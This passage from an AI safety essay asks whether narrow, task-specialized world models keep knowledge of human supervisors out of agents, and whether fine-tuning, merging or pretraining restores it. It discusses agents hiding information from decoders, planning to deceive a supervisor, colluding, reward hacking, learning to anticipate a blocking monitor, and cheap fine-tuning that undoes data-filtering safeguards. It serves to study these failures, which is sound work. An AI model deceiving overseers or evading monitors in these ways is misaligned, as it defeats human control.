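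Developers who wanted to rely on a world model lacking certain information would have to check the whole agent for it. Drexler suggests training another network to extract that information from the system's internal representations. If the network fails, the information is probably absent, unless the system has learned to hide it. That may be too optimistic, because a decoder failed to recover the ball in Breakout even though MuZero was probably tracking it.

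Withholding the information is more reliable. Drexler points out that a system can't use information that its inputs never contained, during training or afterwards, unless it can infer that information from other inputs. A robot that has sensors in the floor tiles it drives over but no camera never sees the supervisor, though it might infer that someone is there if the door shuts by itself. Because this protection comes from the choice of sensors, it would work equally well for a model that learned to predict everything it observed.

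### Limiting what systems are for

Drexler also describes how training can remove unnecessary knowledge. He compares optimised AI systems to race cars, which are built for speed and can't carry a load of passengers. If developers optimise a system for a limited task and penalise the use of computing resources, capabilities that don't help with the task become wasteful. They can set the penalty above the real price of computing to limit what the system models and plans. Drexler writes that components optimised for AI development would have no spare time for thoughts of world domination.

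This goes further than value equivalence. MuZero's loss does little to push information about the lamp out of the network's hidden states. A direct penalty on stored information would do more, but it would be hard to set, because a weak penalty might leave the lamp in place and a strong one might remove details the tasks need. Even a well-chosen penalty wouldn't remove information about a supervisor who affects reward.

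Yet Drexler thinks a system can know a great deal and still be safe. His example is machine translation. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, but its job would still be only to turn one text into another. On this view, the limited task makes the system safe. Drexler adds that similar knowledge would be very dangerous in an autonomous company that pursued profit without constraints.

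A narrow task can also be risky. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained in part to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to keep conversations going as long as possible. This objective is narrower than running a company, but a system that pursues it well has to learn a lot about people and how to hold their attention. A value-equivalent model for this task would have to include that knowledge.

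The physicist Anthony Aguirre also argues for limiting what AI systems can do. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, recommends "Tool AI", meaning controllable systems that don't combine high autonomy, generality and capability. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which is very capable but narrow and easy to control. He doesn't claim that every tool is safe, and compares tools to a chainsaw and uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger.

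A narrow task may not lead to a narrow model. Driving is nominally one task, but Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough for safety. A useful driving model has to include pedestrians and predict what they will do, whereas a Go program doesn't need to predict anything outside the board. It is therefore easiest to leave knowledge out of a model in games and other closed settings, where there is also less need for protection.

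Keep The Future Human sets a demanding standard for control, under which a guarantee should give the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. The fact that the robot's tasks never involved the supervisor doesn't meet this standard. It is a reason to expect the network to lack information about the supervisor, but it doesn't tell us how likely it is that some part of the network contains that information anyway.

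### Broad knowledge without goals

Bengio and colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs the ability to affect the world, goals to pursue, and intelligence, which includes knowledge. Removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of it. A task-limited world model reduces the agent's knowledge. Their proposed "Scientist AI" is nearly the opposite design, since it would keep broad knowledge but have no goals and do nothing except answer questions.

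The Scientist AI would combine a world model, which would generate causal theories to explain what it had observed, with an inference machine, which would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Its training objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the theories and data, and would not depend on what anyone wanted to happen. By contrast, rewards determine which facts a value-equivalent model has to get right.

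Bengio and colleagues also think that some narrow agents could be safe enough to use if their limited abilities made loss of control sufficiently unlikely, though several narrow agents might still collude. They suggest restricting such an agent to its domain and having a Scientist AI check its proposed actions.

In the storeroom, the robot would plan a route with its narrow model, and the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the route would harm the supervisor. If the probability was above some threshold, the system would block the plan. This is a good way to prevent accidental harm, because only the Scientist AI, which has no goals, models the supervisor.

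But training may remove this separation. If the robot loses reward when the Scientist AI blocks its plans, its model has to predict which plans will be blocked. That depends on where the supervisor is, so the supervisor becomes relevant to the robot's tasks. To prevent this, developers would have to exclude the effects of blocked plans from the robot's training, and the robot would then keep proposing plans that the Scientist AI blocks.

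Broad knowledge also creates a risk that narrow knowledge avoids. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. A storeroom model that omits the supervisor would at least need more training before anyone could use it to plan how to deceive the supervisor.

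Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for danger, and they say technical measures need support from laws and treaties. Aguirre also worries that it may be hard to build very general and capable systems that people can't easily make autonomous. One of his suggestions is to train "myopic" systems with little ability to plan. Richens and colleagues' result for one-step goals gives this some support, since an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities.

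### Extracting a model for oversight

Richens and colleagues see a safety benefit in agents that know a lot. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the agent's environment, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out or to predict how people will respond. Overseers may not have such a model, especially if the agent understands its environment better. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that overseers could extract one from the agent's choices.

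Extracting the model wouldn't require access to the agent's internal workings, and the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. Accuracy would improve most for agents that are good at long sequences of goals. Richens and colleagues also expect problems such as reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend) to matter most for these agents. They call for practical methods that work at larger scales.

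Drexler and Aguirre mainly discuss how broad a system's tasks and abilities should be, while Bengio, Richens and their colleagues, and Kumar and Garrabrant focus more directly on what a system knows.

| Source | Main subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Breadth of systems, and sometimes the content of their models | Limit the task; limiting knowledge can help but isn't always necessary |
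| Keep The Future Human | Breadth of systems | Don't combine high autonomy, generality and capability |
| Bengio and colleagues | Content of world models, and goals | Build a broad model without goals |
| Richens and colleagues | Content of world models | Competent agents have accurate models, which overseers could extract |
| Kumar and Garrabrant | Content of world models | Be cautious about designs that model humans |

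An argument for narrow systems therefore does not necessarily support narrow world models, because a system with a narrow task, such as translation, can have broad knowledge. Even a MuZero agent trained on a thousand tasks can have a model that omits something important if none of those tasks depended on it.

Extracting a world model from an agent's choices also conflicts with the hope that the model will stay narrow. If the storeroom robot is competent only at tasks involving the door and the box, overseers can't learn from its choices when the supervisor is likely to be in its way. They can learn this if the robot is competent at enough goals involving the supervisor, but then the robot may be able to use the information too. The theorem also allows agents to be ignorant of rare transitions, and many accidents are rare. Even a perfect extracted model would show only how the environment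 responds to the robot's actions, so overseers would still have to find out what the robot was trying to do.

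## Whether task specialization lasts when a system is extended

Even if omitting the supervisor from the storeroom robot's world model makes the robot safer, that protection lasts only while the model lacks this information. Developers often extend a useful system by training it on new tasks, merging it with other systems, or rebuilding it on top of a large pretrained model. Any of these changes can add the missing information about the supervisor, even if nobody intends it.

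### Fine-tuning on new tasks

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing network further, usually on new data or a new task. Fine-tuning on a single new task can make the model learn about the supervisor if the task's reward depends on the supervisor, and the model may have very little to learn. If the supervisor comes and goes independently of everything else, the probabilities of arriving and leaving at each step describe this behaviour completely. Someone who watched 64 steps with the supervisor present could estimate a 0.2 chance of leaving with a typical error of 0.05. A neural network would need more examples, but the robot's stored camera images may already contain them. A developer could then calculate the new reward for old recordings without collecting new data.

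Agents can learn new tasks quickly once they can practise them, as MuZero did in Anand and colleagues' robot-arm experiment. They also tend to forget old tasks, so fine-tuning might only replace one specialization with another, but developers have ways to prevent this. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* adapted TD-MPC2 models to 10 new tasks at once, using 100,000 steps of experience per task. The models kept about 35% of their average score on the 70 original tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, and about 94% with the paper's method. The method stores the best recordings from each old task and penalises the adapted network if its hidden states, predictions or actions on them differ from the original network's. A system extended this way accumulates knowledge. The 35% figure also measures only performance, and a network can retain knowledge that it no longer uses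 well.

### Adding tasks to a shared model

Sharing one model between tasks can reduce the number of parameters needed. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports that a single agent for 26 Atari games averaged 110.4% of human performance with half as many parameters as 26 separate models from an earlier system, STORM, which averaged 114.2%.

Merging tasks from the same building could greatly affect safety, whereas merging unrelated games has little effect. Suppose one robot has a world model that covers the door and the charger, and another, which mops the floor when nobody is there, has one that predicts when the supervisor is likely to be away. Neither robot can plan to damage the charger while the supervisor is away. A shared model trained on both robots' tasks might contain everything needed for that plan, even though no task involved it. Separate safety arguments for the two robots would therefore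 not cover the merged system.

Keeping the tasks partly separate within the network may not prevent such combinations. The adaptation method described above starts learning a new task by exploring briefly at random. It then picks the old task whose dynamics best predict what happened, and separately picks an old task for the reward, value and policy predictors. For one new task, picking an object out of a bin, it combined the dynamics from pulling a coffee mug with the predictors from pressing a handle.

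### Starting from a broadly pretrained model

Developers may also have to train broadly first because narrow training doesn't work. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI*. A network receives 64 random bits and four switches. Each switch selects its own four bits, and the network has to compute whether the number of ones among the selected bits is odd or even. With all four switches on, the answer depends on 16 bits.

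This composite task is very hard to learn directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, and a network that uses only 15 of the right bits can do no better than guess randomly. Finding one switch's four bits is much easier because there are only about 635,000 possibilities. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks together with the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone did. The successful networks probably worked out the four simple answers first and then combined them.

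The researchers stress that the task is contrived, and that some specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need training on a broad range of text. The extra tasks were also parts of the skill the researchers wanted, like practising with the storeroom door before attempting a route through it. The experiment shows that training on one task can be too narrow, but it doesn't show that a network must learn about things its task never depends on.

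Large language models start with much broader knowledge. Zhu notes that a model trained only to predict the next piece of text may still learn how environments behave. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that this training doesn't directly teach a model what its actions will do, and that developers have begun to add a separate training objective for that.

Alibaba's Qwen team did so on a large scale in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), using over 10 million records of agents interacting with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, Android phones and desktop computers. The model learns to predict the environment's response from the interaction so far and the agent's latest action. Training begins with ordinary text prediction on these records and on specialist material about law, medicine, finance and other fields. The model is then trained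 to reason about the next response before predicting it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards its predictions based on an AI judge's comparison with the real response and some automatic checks.

This is almost the opposite of value equivalence, because the model is trained to predict the environment's whole response, whether or not it affects any task's reward. The model's knowledge is broad but far from full. The larger of the team's two models scored an average of 58.7 out of 100 for the accuracy and realism of its predictions, slightly ahead of every other model tested.

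In one experiment, the team took a general language model and applied only the reinforcement-learning stage, using only command-line data. After 100 training steps, its predictions had improved in three other environments too:

| Environment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Command line (used in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
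| Calls to external tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

Training only on command-line records didn't limit the model's gains to that domain. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. Command-line records contain little about search results, so the training probably also helped the model use knowledge it already had. Some of the gain may also come from learning what the judges reward, since similar judges scored all four environments.

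Better prediction also made the model a better agent. After training on single predictions, without taking any actions, it improved on seven agent benchmarks, three of them in domains that the prediction training had not included. On one of those three, Claw-Eval, its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) describes a more decision-aware form of this training. A language agent states what it believes about the environment and which open questions could change its next action, and these statements guide its training. This focus limits what the extra training adds, but it doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. A storeroom robot built on a language model would still know that supervisors leave rooms and come back, and would lack only knowledge of this particular supervisor's habits.

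### Cutting a general network down

Developers could try to restore specialization by *pruning*, or deleting the parts of a network that a chosen task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate composite skills. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, then briefly retrained the rest. Even when they deleted as many neurons as that skill could tolerate, they could often recover some of the other skill with a little retraining. The two skills shared more neurons in some networks than in others.

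A penalty on the network's weights worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill, minimising

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes all of an unneeded neuron's weights towards zero together. After this training, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

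They also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialize it in Python code. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method hadn't found a separate set of Python neurons. Pruning a general model took less data than training a small one from scratch, which gives developers another reason to start with a general model. The researchers didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other knowledge, so the evidence that a penalty can remove a skill comes only from the artificial task.

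### Filtering the training data

Developers can instead keep knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The stronger of their two filters removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8 to 9% of documents. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that models could guess without knowing the subject.

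The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and their general abilities didn't suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression in those other models but didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered ones.

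A filtered model could still use the omitted information when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a suppression method called circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the text in the original training, isn't much. They expect the cost of good data to be the main obstacle, since the data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had the data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing.

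Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar study on models that learn patterns in protein sequences, filtering viral proteins out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance, at a cost that rose with model size but stayed under $80 even for the largest model. An extension can also restore part of an omitted ability without including any of the omitted material. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, a filtered model closed 63% of its original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral ones. This differs from the Wikipedia result, perhaps because non-viral proteins resemble viral ones much more than encyclopedia articles resemble specialist biology.

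Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the language model GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens about medicine, which removed medical ability with less loss of related knowledge than filtering whole documents.

Neither Michaud and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues studied value-equivalent models. Their networks answered questions about bits, recognised digits or predicted text, and none learned environment dynamics from rewards. The difference matters most for filtering, where the model never receives the omitted information. A MuZero-style robot may see the supervisor every day and fail to model them only because no reward required it. This omission is probably easier to reverse, because O'Brien and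 colleagues consider getting the data the main obstacle, and the robot's recordings already contain the data.

### What a developer would have to show

A developer who claims a system is safe because it is specialized has to name the knowledge the system lacks, and show that this knowledge is missing and that the system can't easily acquire it. Four tests could provide evidence of this.

The developer could replace the reward with one that depends on the omitted feature, such as a reward for opening the door just after the supervisor leaves. In a MuZero-style agent, the developer would keep the encoder and latent dynamics function fixed and train new reward, value and policy predictors. If the agent then plans well, its model probably contains knowledge of the feature, unless the new predictors learned it during the test. If it plans badly, the cause may be poor predictors or too little search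 rather than missing knowledge. Repeating the test with a new reward that involves only the door would help to rule out those causes. The test can also miss knowledge that matters only for rewards nobody tried.

Decoding tests directly for information about the supervisor in the agent's hidden states and in the layers of its other networks. A decoder can miss information, as probably happened with the ball in Breakout, especially if the information is spread across many neurons or stored in a complicated form. It can also find information that the agent never uses.

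Goal queries estimate the dynamics from the agent's choices, without examining its internals. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence at only a small subset of goals, so an auditor could concentrate on the supervisor's behaviour. But the agent has to accept goals about the supervisor, and a robot built for a few fixed tasks may not. Failing at those goals doesn't prove that the robot is ignorant of the supervisor's behaviour, and neither does failing Lu and colleagues' certification. Goal queries can also miss rare transitions and anything known to an agent that looks only one step ahead.

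The last test measures how much data and computing the agent needs to learn a task that requires the missing knowledge. The developer fine-tunes copies of the agent until they reach a set score, and trains a new network from scratch for comparison. If the agent learns much faster than the new network, it may already have had some of the knowledge, or it may just have useful general skills. The result is only an upper limit, because someone else may find a method that needs less data or computing. Supplying passages, as O'Brien and colleagues did, takes almost no resources, so the test should also include giving the agent the information without training it.

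The first three tests are better at finding knowledge than at proving its absence. The fourth produces a number that the developer can use in a safety argument, such as "restoring this ability takes at most 200 hours of robot time", and the developer can then ask who could get that much robot time. All four results apply only to the version tested. Since fine-tuning on permitted data can restore part of a missing ability, the developer would have to repeat the tests after every update.

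### Limiting later training and access

A defender of specialization can reply that most of these problems arise because someone changes the system. The developer could freeze the network's weights, keep them on its own computers and refuse to add tasks. The low training cost of $80 wouldn't matter if nobody else could train the model.

This reply works for some systems. A storeroom robot with fixed weights and a memory of only a few camera images can't learn the supervisor's habits. But an agent with a longer memory can learn even if its weights are fixed. AdA works out hidden rules without changing its weights, and a robot that kept a record of the past week could notice when the supervisor usually leaves. The filtered language models also used facts from passages in their input. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company controlling access to its model could use this weakness of filtering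 by supplying sensitive information only to users it trusts.

The reply fails for models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them. Developers can make the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER* (2026), researchers actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining instead of only filtering it out. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge then took about 20 times as much fine-tuning text, though still only 2.09 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the relevant data.

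Even if the weights are private, the limits have to apply to the developer, who has the most to gain from extending the system. A complete ban on training would be hard to follow, because the robot needs an update whenever someone rearranges the storeroom. A more realistic rule would allow updates for the existing tasks and require new tests before each release.

Specialization is still useful if the limits hold. Controlling access to a broad model stops outsiders from changing it, but the model can already use everything it has learned, while a narrow model would have to learn more first. If the limits fail, specialization provides only a delay equal to the time fine-tuning takes. The delay could be short for the storeroom robot, but the developer could lengthen it by deleting old recordings or removing the supervisor from the images before storing them.
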